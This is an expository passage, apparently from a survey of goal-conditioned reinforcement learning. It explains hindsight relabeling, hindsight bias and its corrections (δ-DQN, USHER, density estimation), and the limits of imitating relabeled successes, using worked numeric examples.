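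Some losses don't show up in the averages. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, two of the five algorithms did much worse with random queries than with whole-state goals, scoring 54% instead of 82% and 30% instead of 61%. Queries that marked meaningful groups of coordinates, such as the robot's pose, recovered only part of these losses.

A fixed map has the disadvantage that changing the definition of success means training again. With queries, the same trained network can accept a new definition with each command. To test this, the researchers commanded one trained agent to pursue seven kinds of goal, with 100 episodes for each kind, and compared it with an agent trained on whole-state goals:

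| What has to match | Whole-state goals | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position on the table | 93% | 100% |
| Cube's direction | 58% | 57% |
| Cube's position and direction | 52% | 29% |
| Cube's position in the air | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper's position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper's position and direction | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper's position, direction and opening | 59% | 85% |

The agent trained with queries did clearly better on five of the seven, but clearly worse when the cube had to have both the right position and the right direction. So an agent that can be given a goal isn't necessarily good at reaching it. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few suitable examples, or that learning many definitions at once causes interference.

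The method also assumes that the interesting facts are already coordinates of the state. The simulator supplies the cube's position as three numbers, which a query can pick out. A camera image has no such coordinates, so the researchers expect visual tasks to require learned features or language descriptions instead.

### The box that nobody touched

A query about the cube's position is also satisfied when the arm leaves the cube alone. Similarly, in HER, if the arm never touches the box, every relabeled step counts as a success. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such data can do real harm. The data are good evidence only for cases where the box is already on its target and the arm should stay away from it. In nearly all commanded goals, the box starts off its target and the arm has to touch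 it.

Early in training, these empty outcomes can easily outnumber the useful ones. In many of the environments Chuck and colleagues used, the relevant contacts took up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the time. At 0.01%, an agent with 100-step episodes would touch the object in at most about one episode in a hundred.

Earlier methods dealt with this indirectly, by replaying some experience more often than the rest. *Energy-based prioritization* favors episodes with more physical energy, and a box at rest contributes none. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead favors hindsight goals with a large *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the current Q-value and the value that the Bellman update moves it toward. This should also make experience with untouched boxes less likely to be replayed, because its relabeled steps all earn 0 and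 little error remains once the agent has learned to expect 0.

In Luu and Yoo's experiments, plain HER needed 925,000 steps to reach a 95% success rate at pushing, while energy-based prioritization needed 225,000 and their own method 190,000. At sliding a puck, energy-based prioritization was slower than plain HER. It took 930,000 steps to reach a 45% success rate, compared with 665,000 for plain HER and 545,000 for their method.

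For a box on a table, one could also check whether the box has moved. That check fails when objects move by themselves. In a simulated air hockey task that Chuck and colleagues used, the table slopes, so the puck slides down toward the agent's end, and the episode stops when it gets there. If the agent misses, the puck has still moved a long way, though the agent did not touch it, so it passes the check. Its final position becomes the hindsight goal, and relabeling rewards the agent for missing.

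Chuck and colleagues therefore test whether the object would have behaved differently if something else had been absent. Suppose the puck reverses direction just as the paddle meets it. Without the paddle, the puck would have kept sliding, so the two interacted. If the paddle is on the other side of the table, removing it doesn't change the puck's motion, so the two did not interact.

The program can't remove the paddle from a finished episode, so it uses a learned model that predicts each object's next state from the current states of all the objects. The program can mask any object in the model's input. If the puck's actual next state is more than about 2.7 times as probable with the paddle included as with it masked, the step counts as an interaction.

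The model ideally needs episodes without an object to learn what happens when that object is absent. Most environments always contain the same objects, so the researchers simulated absence for the robot and air hockey tasks. They looked for steps in which an object behaved as expected from its own previous state. Probably nothing else was acting on the object in those steps, so the program could randomly hide other objects from the model without making the example false. A second network learned to detect interactions directly from the state, which is faster and smooths out some of the model's errors.

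The program then looks for a chain of influence from the agent's actions to the target object. In air hockey, the action moves the paddle and the paddle strikes the puck. From that step on, the puck's position counts as something the agent brought about, and the program draws its hindsight goal from one of these later steps. If an episode contains no such chain, the program stores it under its commanded goal but doesn't relabel it. The researchers call the whole procedure *Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions*, or HInt. In versions with extra obstacles, false detections could produce false chains, so the researchers checked only whether the object under the agent's direct control had acted on the target.

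The detector was fairly accurate. On test data in which half the examples were interactions, its error rate was 5.1% for a robot arm pushing a block, 7.2% for a robot in a kitchen and 11.3% for air hockey. The best rival methods had error rates of 6.2%, 19.7% and 14.3%. But the detector was wrong about a quarter of the time in an artificial problem with six interacting quantities.

When Chuck and colleagues trained agents with DDPG on ten versions of their tasks, HInt learned at least as fast as the other methods, and up to four times as fast measured in steps. A sample of 3,000 goals from a task with colliding shapes helps explain why. The filter removed trivial goals, such as those the target object already satisfied at the start, and the rest resembled the commanded goals much more closely. Detected interactions worked as well as true contacts from the simulator, and sometimes better.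 The researchers suspect this is because the detector ignores contacts too slight to matter.

The fourfold figure comes from the main comparison, in which ordinary HER used only the final state of each episode as a hindsight goal, even though the 2017 experiments had already found that random later states work better. A smaller test with three seeds suggests that the filter helps with either choice. The filter reduces the number of steps but increases computing time. A run with the learned detector took 21 hours for the block, against 15 for ordinary HER, and 62 hours for the colliding shapes, against 23.

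The filter is also less useful when the goal isn't to act on objects, as in some walking tasks. Most of a car's or drone's interactions with objects are collisions, so keeping only the episodes with interactions would teach the agent about the wrong outcomes.

### Learning about every goal at once

A program can also learn about all outcomes instead of picking out the useful ones. Kaelbling's all-goals updating does this, and Matthews and colleagues revived it with a neural network under the name LEO, for "Learning Everything all at Once".

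LEO's network takes only the state as input, whereas an ordinary goal-conditioned network also takes the goal. It outputs a grid of Q-values with a row for every goal and a column for every action. To pursue a commanded goal, the agent looks up that goal's row and takes the action with the highest value. After each step, the program checks the new state against every goal on the list and applies the Bellman update to every row at once.

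The researchers tested LEO in Craftax, a computer game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for each episode, and the agent sees only part of it. A whole-state goal would make no sense there because the agent never sees the same scene twice, so the researchers wrote a list of 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood, standing to the left of a furnace or reaching the third level of the dungeon. A single moment in the game can satisfy several of these goals, so each goal has its own success test, and there is no achieved-goal map that returns a single goal for each state.

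On the full game, LEO did considerably better than methods that learned only about the commanded goal, and it also beat a version of HER. The performance of PPO, an ordinary method, fell steadily as the researchers lengthened the list of goals, because the agent learned about only one goal from each step. LEO's performance held steady once the list had more than about 150 goals. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, however, LEO did worse than HER, and PPO did well without any relabeling.

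LEO was often worse than the ordinary methods at easy goals, even in the full game. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network not receiving the goal as input. A network that receives the goal at the start can use all its computation for that goal, whereas LEO computes values for all 512 goals and then uses only the row for the current one. They call LEO's approach *late fusion*, because the state and the goal are combined only at the end.

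LEO's list has to be finite, so for mazes where any point could be a goal, the researchers laid a grid over the floor and replaced each target with the nearest grid point. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller of two mazes and roughly tied with the best of them in the larger one. A fine grid works on a floor, but the number of points grows too quickly when goals have many dimensions. Continuous actions also cut training speed by about 70%, because each goal then requires its own action and its own calculation when the policy learns.

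### From accident to command

To keep LEO's strengths without its weakness at easy goals, Matthews and colleagues trained it alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network that learns only about commanded goals, using the same experience for both. In one version, *Dual LEO*, the agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' Q-values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO and 0.7 on the ordinary network.

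Their explanation of why this works describes how an accident can turn into a skill. Suppose the agent has never managed to hold a piece of coal when given that goal. Rewards are positive for success and zero otherwise, so the ordinary network's values for the coal goal are all close to zero. Then the agent happens to dig up a piece while pursuing some other goal.

The ordinary network learns nothing about coal from this, because coal wasn't the command. LEO updates every row, including the one for coal, so it gets a rough estimate of which actions lead there. Suppose it estimates the value of digging at 0.10 and of walking away at 0.04. When the program next commands coal, the ordinary network's value for both actions is zero, so the weighted averages are 0.03 and 0.012. Both are tiny, but the one for digging is higher, so the agent now follows LEO's rough estimates and sometimes gets the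 coal.

That success happened under the command for coal, so the ordinary network can now learn from it, and its values grow as successes accumulate. Suppose it comes to assign 0.5 to digging and 0.8 to first making a better tool, while LEO still assigns them 0.10 and 0.04. The weighted averages are now 0.38 and 0.572, so the agent makes the tool. LEO's crude estimates got the agent started, but the ordinary network's more precise values now outweigh them.

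The researchers checked the coal example by taking agents at different stages of training and letting each network choose the actions alone. LEO learned to get coal early but did it badly, and the ordinary network later overtook it and ended up much better. An ordinary network trained without LEO never learned to get coal. The pattern was similar in the simpler game after 50 million steps. Of the goals that the agent could sometimes reach, only LEO could reach the nine hardest, while the ordinary network was usually better at those the agent had mostly mastered. These results support the proposed order of events, though they are averages over several runs and don't trace any particular accident through training.

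In the main experiments, the program commanded only goals that the agent had already met, so digging up coal by chance also added coal to the possible commands. When the researchers dropped this rule and commanded goals from the whole list, every method did worse on the full game, but LEO's lead grew. LEO could still learn from an episode whose commanded goal was impossible.

Like HER, LEO depends on what the agent happens to reach. After a billion steps, the combined agent got one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, two pieces in 23% and three in 7%. It made a stone pickaxe 87% of the time and reached the first level below the surface 20% of the time, but it almost never got iron. For more than half of the 512 goals, its success rate rounded to zero.

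Coal could become a goal at all only because someone had written it on the list. The other methods also leave part of the choice to the designer:

| Approach | What can become a goal | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| HER on the arm tasks | The position of the object, or of the gripper | The achieved-goal map and a success test with its tolerance |
| Whole-state goals | Any recorded state | A distance between states and a tolerance |
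| Learned image goals | The code of a camera image | Images to train on, an autoencoder and a distance between codes |
| Goal-set relabeling | Any recorded values of any set of coordinates | The coordinates, the tolerances and a rule for drawing queries, plus a query with each command |
| Relabeling with interactions | The state of one object after the agent has affected it | The division of the state into objects, the target object, its success test and the threshold for an interaction |
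| LEO | Any entry on a finite list | The list and a success test for every entry |

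## When the outcome was luck

An agent that reaches an outcome once may not reach it again by taking the same action. If the agent was lucky, hindsight relabeling makes the action look more reliable than it is. Researchers call this overestimate *hindsight bias*. The bias matters for the claim about flailing because an agent that flails reaches many of its outcomes by luck.

### A jump that works one time in four

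Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a goal g. It can jump, which lands it on g one time in four and otherwise strands it somewhere else for the rest of the episode, or it can walk along a safe route that always arrives on the sixth step. The agent earns 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the program commands g in every episode. The jump is then worth 0.25. The reward for walking comes five steps later than the reward for a successful jump, so walking is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and is the better choice.

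Now add HER with the usual four relabeled copies for each original, and take four jumps, one of which lands on g. The buffer receives 4 originals and 16 copies. The originals all have g as their goal, and one of them is a success. The four copies of the lucky jump also have g as their goal, because that is where the agent ended up, and all four are successes. The other 12 copies have different goals, namely the places where the agent got stuck. So the buffer holds eight samples of jumping with the goal g, and five of them are successes. In terms of shares, the estimate for the jump is

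(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.625

The estimate for the safe route stays at 0.59 because that route has no failures to remove. The agent therefore jumps, and its success rate falls from 100% to 25%. More practice doesn't help, because further jumps would add successes and failures under g in the same five-to-three ratio.

With k copies per original, each success enters the buffer k + 1 times under g and each failure only once. Relabeling thus multiplies the odds of success by k + 1:

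| Copies per original | Estimate for the jump | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Walks |
| 1 | 0.40 | Walks |
| 2 | 0.50 | Walks |
| 3 | 0.57 | Walks |
| 4 | 0.625 | Jumps |
| 8 | 0.75 | Jumps |

Any relabeling inflates the estimate for the jump, but the agent's behavior changes only once that estimate exceeds the alternative's. The ratios that worked best in the 2017 experiments, four and eight, are both high enough here to make the agent wrongly choose the jump.

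Commanding a wider variety of goals makes the problem worse. If the program commanded g in only one episode in ten, and the agent jumped equally often in the rest, the originals under g would be a tenth as common, while the lucky copies would stay as common. The estimate would rise to 0.205 / 0.22, about 0.93.

### Why the goal gives away the outcome

Each of those five successes is recorded accurately, but the way the program selects them causes an error. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls it a *survivorship bias*, since relabeling turns every episode into a success at something. Like someone who studies lotteries mostly by interviewing winners, the learner can overestimate the chance of success.

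The case for relabeling assumes that a goal has no effect on what an action does. Matthews and colleagues state this condition for the commanded goal, where it holds because the program sets that goal before the agent acts. But the program picks a hindsight goal afterwards. A jump relabeled with the goal g must have landed on g, so the goal reveals the outcome.

Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe two equivalent ways of drawing the samples used in HER. In HER, the environment produces the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the program then picks a goal g with probability p(g | s, a, s′). Picking the goal first, with probability p(g | s, a), and then drawing the next state from p(s′ | s, a, g) would give the same pairs of next state and goal. The agent in effect trains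 in an altered world where actions are more likely to lead to its goal.

The paper illustrates the result with an agent that has to walk around a cliff in a small grid, where noise sometimes pushes it sideways. The best policy avoids squares where a push could send the agent over the edge. When the agent does fall, relabeling assigns the episode a different goal, so the fall hardly counts against the path it was on. The agent trained with HER chose a shorter path with a greater risk of falling.

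Substitute goals chosen independently of the outcome don't cause this distortion. Goals picked at random would therefore be unbiased, though they rarely help. Kaelbling's all-goals updating and the LEO network also avoid the bias because they learn about the goals that a step missed as well as those it reached, so four jumps would give g one success and three failures.

### When HER is biased and when it isn't

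Researchers at OpenAI knew about the problem by 2018, when *Ingredients for robotics research*, which accompanied OpenAI's suite of robot tasks, listed an "Unbiased HER" among its requests for research. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (2021), Blier and Ollivier proved two results that show when the bias occurs.

For their first theorem, Blier and Ollivier add a deliberately bad action to any environment with a finite number of states. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there forever. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this *freeze action* for every goal and from every state where the agent isn't already frozen. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and visits every state.

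The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 states, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at its goal. An action that leads straight to the goal and keeps the agent there has a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The freeze action does this one time in a hundred, so its value is 0.09. Suppose also that the program commands all goals equally often, the agent tries the freeze action equally often under each, and 80% of the samples are relabeled. Among the samples of freezing with a given goal, the relabeled 80% are all successes, because a frozen agent stays in one state, which is the only possible hindsight goal. Of the remaining 20%, one in a hundred is a success. The estimated chance of success is therefore 80.2%, and the estimated value is about 7.2 instead of 0.09.

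A reliable three-step route is worth 7.29 and a reliable four-step route is worth 6.56. The agent would therefore freeze itself whenever the goal was more than three steps away, and would fail 99 times in 100.

The second theorem concerns *deterministic* environments, where the state and action together determine the next state. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is unbiased there, provided that every state is reachable from every other and the agent keeps trying every action. Relabeling still changes how often the agent trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but the goal adds no information about the next state. The correct Q-values are therefore a stable solution, and with finitely many states they are the only one. The theorem covers only the average update, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn quickly or accurately.

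The theorem helps explain why HER did so well in the robot experiments, since the arm's simulator is deterministic. Random exploration doesn't make the outcome of an action random, because the buffer records the action the agent actually took. Noise that enters after that action does, for example when a motor doesn't execute a command exactly.

Lanka and Wu's *ARCHER* (2018), which Schroecker and Isbell believe was the first paper to identify a bias in HER, attributes the bias to the policy. It argues that relabeling wrongly assumes the agent would have chosen the same action if it had been pursuing the hindsight goal. That assumption is just as false in a deterministic environment, where HER is unbiased, so it can't be the source of the bias in one-step Q-learning. *ARCHER* corrects for the bias by changing the rewards for relabeled experience. Schramm and colleagues describe the effect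 as giving hindsight goals more weight, which in the jump example would raise the estimate above 0.625.

### Counting all the outcomes

Blier and Ollivier also devised δ-DQN, a method that deals with the rarity of success without hindsight bias. In a space of n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a given point by luck shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving this tolerance makes an accidental success 64 times rarer. δ-DQN shrinks the tolerance to zero and scales up the reward to compensate. The program can then calculate the average effect of the reward exactly instead of waiting for a success.

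If the values are in a table, each stored step changes two entries:

q(s, a, m(s)) ← q(s, a, m(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η [γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

Here η is the learning rate, m(s) is the goal the agent had already achieved before it acted, and g is a goal the program draws at random, regardless of what happened. The quantity q is the Q-value multiplied by the number of goals, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Every step raises the value for a goal the agent has achieved. It also moves the value for a random goal toward the value expected from the next state, which lowers it when that expected value is zero. Once the values are correct, the increases and decreases cancel on average. The outcome of a jump affects only the value for the random goal, so failures count as much as successes.

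The disadvantage is higher variance. A random goal usually has little to do with the current step, so information about a success spreads slowly to earlier states. Choosing more relevant goals would speed this up, but Blier and Ollivier see no obvious way to do so without bringing the bias back. The network also has to output very large values near a goal and very small ones everywhere else, which is hard to do accurately.

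In their experiments, the agent moved through a space with four or six coordinates, each of which wrapped around like a clock face, and every move was slightly noisy. When the researchers added the freeze action to the four-coordinate version, HER failed, while δ-DQN and an ordinary method without hindsight both learned. With six coordinates and no freeze action, the ordinary method failed because it almost never reached its goals. HER learned fastest in every environment where it learned at all, so a little noise did not outweigh its advantages. Above 15 coordinates, HER still worked but δ-DQN no longer learned. δ-DQN also failed to push a box with the simulated arm, even though the arm often hit the box by chance.

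Schroecker and Isbell had taken another approach in 2020, *universal value density estimation*. If the agent earns a reward only for reaching g, the Q-value of an action depends on how likely the agent is to end up at g afterwards, with later arrivals counting for less. Hindsight data can provide a direct estimate of this likelihood. HER in effect calculates the share of successes among the jumps that have g as their goal (five in eight), while the density method calculates the share of all jumps that landed on g (one in four). Density estimates become noisy for distant outcomes, so the researchers combined them with ordinary updates on commanded goals.

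In the original, deterministic sliding-puck task, the density method learned slightly faster than HER. Another version of the task added noise that grew with the force of the arm's movements, so the agent could reduce its risk by moving more gently. HER again learned quickly at first, but it settled on a noticeably worse policy than the density method did.

### Correcting the odds

USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, keeps HER's relabeling but weights the samples to remove the bias. It gives the Q-value two goals instead of one. The policy receives the *policy goal*, and the *reward goal* determines the reward. The value Q(s, a, g_r, g_π) measures how well the agent will do at reaching g_r while following its policy for g_π. For Kaelbling's delivery robot, one such value would measure its success at reaching the kitchen while heading for the mail room. Relabeling changes only the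 reward goal, so the program can work out how likely each outcome was under the agent's actual behavior, and from that how much the relabeling distorts the data.

The distortion takes the form of a ratio:

bias ratio = p(g_r | s′) / p(g_r | s, a)

The numerator is the probability that a sample is assigned the goal g_r, given the state that followed. The denominator is the same probability without knowledge of that state. The full formula also includes the policy goal and the number of steps left in the episode.

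In the jump example, if the jump landed on g, the sample always has the goal g, whether it is an original or a copy. If the jump missed, the sample has the goal g only if it is an original, which has a chance of 0.2. Before the outcome is known, the chance that a sample has the goal g is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The bias ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for success and 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 for failure. Multiplying the true chances by these ratios gives 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, the same distorted figures as before.

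Dividing by the ratio would undo the distortion, but only if the buffer contains some failures to weight. Pure hindsight data contain none, because a jump that misses g never gets g as its hindsight goal. USHER therefore mixes in a share α of goals drawn at random from the whole goal space, and uses the weight

W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)]

where f is the chance that relabeling alone would pick g. In the jump example, the originals can play the part of the random goals, because they have the goal g whatever happened. They make up four of the eight samples, so α is 0.5. Relabeling picks g with a chance of 0.25 before the outcome is known, 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. That gives a weight of 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4 to each success and 0.25 / 0.125 = 2 to each failure. The five successes now count as 2 and the three failures as 6, and the estimate returns to 2/8,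 or 0.25.

In realistic tasks nobody knows f, so a network learns to estimate it alongside the Q-values. Because large weights make learning unstable, the researchers limited them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. Performance was best with c at about 0.3, which leaves some of the bias in place. In the jump example, these limits would make the weights 0.77 and 1.3 and the estimate about 0.50. That is still twice the true value, but low enough that the agent would walk.

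Schramm and colleagues also show that separating the policy goal from the reward goal removes some of the bias, even without weights. If goals are continuous, a hindsight goal almost never matches the commanded one exactly, so only data with the original goals cover cases where the policy goal and the reward goal are the same. The agent uses the values for those cases when it acts. However, a neural network generalizes between nearby goals, so inflated values for neighboring goals can still affect the values the agent uses.

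### Shortcuts, red lights and wind

The researchers compared USHER with HER in several random environments. The simplest was a grid with a short route and a longer, safe one. The short route passed through an area with a 75% chance of disabling the robot, so it had the same odds as the jump. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 30 steps, with γ at 0.825 and eight hindsight goals for each original goal. In another test, a simulated car had to get past a traffic light that started at a random color and was green for one second, yellow for one and red for four.

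| Test | Source of randomness | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | The short route may disable the robot | Takes the short route | Takes the safe route |
| Traffic light | The starting color | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Throwing a ball at a target | A 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | An obstacle may block the short route | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
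| Wheeled robot, physical | The same | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The wheeled robot trained with HER repeatedly drove into the obstacle when the short route was blocked. When trained with USHER, it hit the obstacle once and then went around. The physical trial is weak evidence because it covered only ten goals and the robot replayed actions worked out in simulation.

USHER did as well as HER on the deterministic robot-arm tasks, but its correction required about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The proof assumes that the agent observes everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing test broke this assumption because the agent could not observe the wind, which was set at the start of each attempt and then stayed constant. USHER still did better than HER there, although its estimates of its own success were too low.

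Schramm and colleagues also believe there is an error in the derivation of an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, which Bai and colleagues published in 2021. The derivation assumes that the chance of moving from one state to the next doesn't depend on the goal. This is true of a commanded goal but not of a hindsight goal, which the program picks from the states that followed. The objection seems sound, because the assumption rules out the dependence that creates the bias.

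More recent work has not solved the problem. Lei and colleagues (2025) build their method on relabeled transitions, which in their words have positive rewards "by construction". That helps when actions are reliable but hides failures when they aren't. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses the goal the agent missed as negative feedback, though for agents that imitate their relabeled actions. HER already gets this kind of feedback from its original, unrelabeled transitions, and the jump example shows that it can be too little.

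### Signs of the bias

The most direct check compares what the agent predicts with what it achieves. Schramm and colleagues take the average discounted reward from an episode and subtract the Q-value predicted at the start. For the jump, the result would be 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375. The comparison has to use commanded goals, because an agent always succeeds at goals chosen in hindsight.

A negative result can have causes other than hindsight bias. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) distinguish hindsight bias from two other errors. Over-optimism arises because the maximum in the Bellman update tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. Off-policy bias comes from adding up rewards over several recorded steps. To isolate off-policy bias, Wu and Chen used deterministic environments, where hindsight bias can't occur. A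 practitioner can do the same by switching off a simulator's randomness. If the gap between prediction and result remains, something other than hindsight bias is causing it.

Another test is to reduce the share of relabeled samples and see whether the gap shrinks, as it does in the jump example. The result needs careful interpretation, because values can depend on the mix of goals for other reasons. *C-Learning* (2020) describes a deterministic environment in which every state leads only to itself. The value of the current state as a goal should be 1, since the agent is certain to stay there. But the program in the example credits a success only when it sets the goal to the next state by design, not when a random goal happens to match. With two states and γ at 0.9, the value is 0.95 if half the goals are random and 0.69 if nine in ten are. Both values are too low, and applying the same success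 test to every sample would correct them.

The learning curve can also provide a clue. In the throwing test, HER improved as quickly as USHER up to a point and then fell behind, much as it did with the noisy puck. Schramm and colleagues found a similar pattern across noise levels with a simulated car. HER did well when the noise was low but overestimated its success more as the noise increased.

The problem may be easiest to spot in the agent's behavior. An affected agent prefers short, risky routes and repeats an action that keeps failing. In extreme cases, it takes the same action whatever the command, as an agent trained with HER did with the freeze action.

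### Hindsight bias in people

The name comes from psychology, and Blier and Ollivier cite Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*. Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events, told some of them the outcome, and asked how likely the various outcomes had been. People who had learned an outcome rated it more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

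HER's error is similar in that knowing the outcome affects an estimate that should not depend on it. Both errors make the outcome seem more inevitable than it was.

In people, however, the distortion occurs when they judge a single event, and it can make a failure seem inevitable as easily as a success. HER's distortion comes from the makeup of the training data, and it inflates the agent's estimate of what an action will achieve in future. The agent never judges how predictable a past episode was. With the right weights, the same records give the correct estimate.

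Another difference is that HER can raise its estimates for all outcomes at once. Someone who raises the probability of one outcome normally has to lower the others, since they must add up to 100%. Suppose that a jump can land in any of four places with equal probability, and that the program commands each place equally often, with the agent jumping every time. With four copies per original, the agent's estimate for each place is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The four estimates add up to 3.4 instead of 1.

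## Learning from accidents without a reward

HER still depends on rewards, which it recomputes for every relabeled transition. But a relabeled episode already contains a starting state, a goal and the actions that led from one to the other, which may be enough to learn from directly. Some methods train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, while others train a network to predict where actions lead. If these methods work, an agent can learn skills from its accidents without anyone writing a reward function. That would make relabeling a more plausible model of what happens when an infant flails.

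### Imitating what worked

Engineers often train robots by *behavioral cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what an expert did in each situation. This is more stable than learning Q-values, but it requires an expert's demonstrations. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, observe that relabeling can supply demonstrations without an expert, because every episode successfully demonstrates how to reach the state it ends in.

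Their method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), trains a policy π(a | s, g, h), where h is the number of steps remaining. The program commands a goal, records the episode and relabels it. Each pair of an earlier and a later step becomes an example of what to do in state s_t to be in state s_{t+h} after h steps, namely the recorded action a_t. An episode of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The program then adjusts the policy to minimize

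L(π) = −average of log π(a_t | s_t, g = s_{t+h}, h)

over all the examples collected so far, and starts again with the new policy. The loss is small when the policy gives the recorded actions a high probability.

The main argument for GCSL is that it defines success as being at the goal when time runs out. By that definition, the wasted flips in the three-bit example were not a mistake, because the agent had three steps to produce 100 and did so. GCSL is also simpler than HER. The version of HER that Ghosh and colleagues used for comparison maintains a policy, a Q-network and a slowly updated copy of each, while GCSL maintains only a policy. GCSL's results also varied less than HER's across nine combinations of network size and training frequency.

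The researchers tested GCSL on five simulated tasks and measured how far from the goal the agent finished. It did much better than HER and PPO at pushing an object and at turning one with a robotic claw, and was slightly worse than PPO at opening a door. Most of these policies did not receive h as an input, so they could in principle have learned roundabout routes, but they learned fairly direct routes.

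*Upside-down reinforcement learning* is a close relative. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied it to practical tasks. The command can be a state to reach, as in GCSL, or an amount of reward to collect within a number of steps. For the second kind, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the loss as

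L = ‖a − π(s, r)‖²

where r is the reward that followed action a in state s. The reward is now an input to the policy, in the position that the goal usually occupies. After training, the user commands the highest reward and the policy returns the action that went with it.

This can go wrong when rewards depend on luck. If such an agent is told to earn a million dollars by tomorrow, it might buy a lottery ticket, because that is what preceded the million in its data. Schmidhuber treated random environments separately and suggested, for example, using expected rewards instead of the rewards that occurred. GCSL and most practical versions of upside-down learning don't make this change.

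### Two actions and two goals

A one-step problem shows what happens to imitation when outcomes are uncertain. Action a leads to outcome A or B with probability 0.5 each. Action b leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. The best choice is therefore b when the command is A, and a when the command is B.

The agent starts by choosing at random under both commands, so when commanded to reach A, it succeeds with probability 0.70. In 1,000 episodes it takes each action 500 times, reaching A 250 times after a and 450 times after b. The program relabels all 700 of these episodes with A as the goal. Since the agent took b in 64.3% of them, the new policy takes b 64.3% of the time when the command is A. Its success rate for that command rises to 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5, or about 0.757.

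For the second round, the program commands A and B equally often and discards the old data. The agent now takes a in 36% of the episodes with the command A and in 83% of those with the command B, which makes about 595 of 1,000 episodes in total. Those 595 reach A about 298 times, and the other 405 reach it about 364 times. Only 55% of the arrivals at A now follow b, so the success rate on A falls to 0.720. Further rounds make it worse:

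| Rounds of imitation | Share of action a in the data | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.690 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.592 | 0.487 |
| In the limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best possible policy | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |

After three rounds, the agent is worse at reaching A than when it acted at random. In the limit it always takes action a, whatever the command, so the goal is still an input to the policy but has no effect on what the agent does.

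Imitation falls short partly because its loss is smallest when the policy takes each action as often as that action preceded the goal, even if one action is clearly better. That is why the first round stops at 0.757. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Imitating the successes of an agent that chose between them at random raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

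The decline after the first round has a different cause. As the agent gets better at reaching B, it takes action a more often, and half of those attempts end at A by accident. The program relabels them as demonstrations of how to reach A, and they crowd out better demonstrations, so the agent gets worse at reaching A. Keeping the old data, as GCSL does, slows this decline but does not stop it.

In Ghosh and colleagues' implementation, the agent moves at random for the first 10,000 steps and then always takes the most probable action. That rule would solve the problem here immediately, because b precedes A more often than a does. This holds only while b makes up at least 36% of the data. If the program commanded A in just one episode in four, b's share would eventually fall below that level, and the agent would switch to a for both goals and never try b again.

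### Averaging before improving

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that the same problem affects the whole family of methods that imitate relabeled experience. They split each round into two steps. If β(a | s, g) is the policy that collected the data, the first step averages it over the goals that the program commanded:

β(a | s) = Σ p(g | s) β(a | s, g)

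where p(g | s) is the share of visits to state s that happened under the command g. The second step adjusts this average for each goal:

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g)

Here Q is the chance of reaching g if the agent takes action a and then follows the average policy, with later arrivals counting for less. Multiplying by Q always improves on the average policy. But averaging discards what the agent had learned about each goal separately, and the improvement may not make up for that loss.

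Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round of imitation can make the agent worse, and that further rounds can make it worse still. A bigger network or more data would not prevent this, since their proof assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. The averaging has no effect when the goals lead the agent through different states, and it can help by reducing noise when they all require similar actions. It does harm when different goals require different actions in the same state. In a small navigation problem where the program commanded one of two goals nine times as often as the other, the agent learned a nearly optimal route only to the common one.

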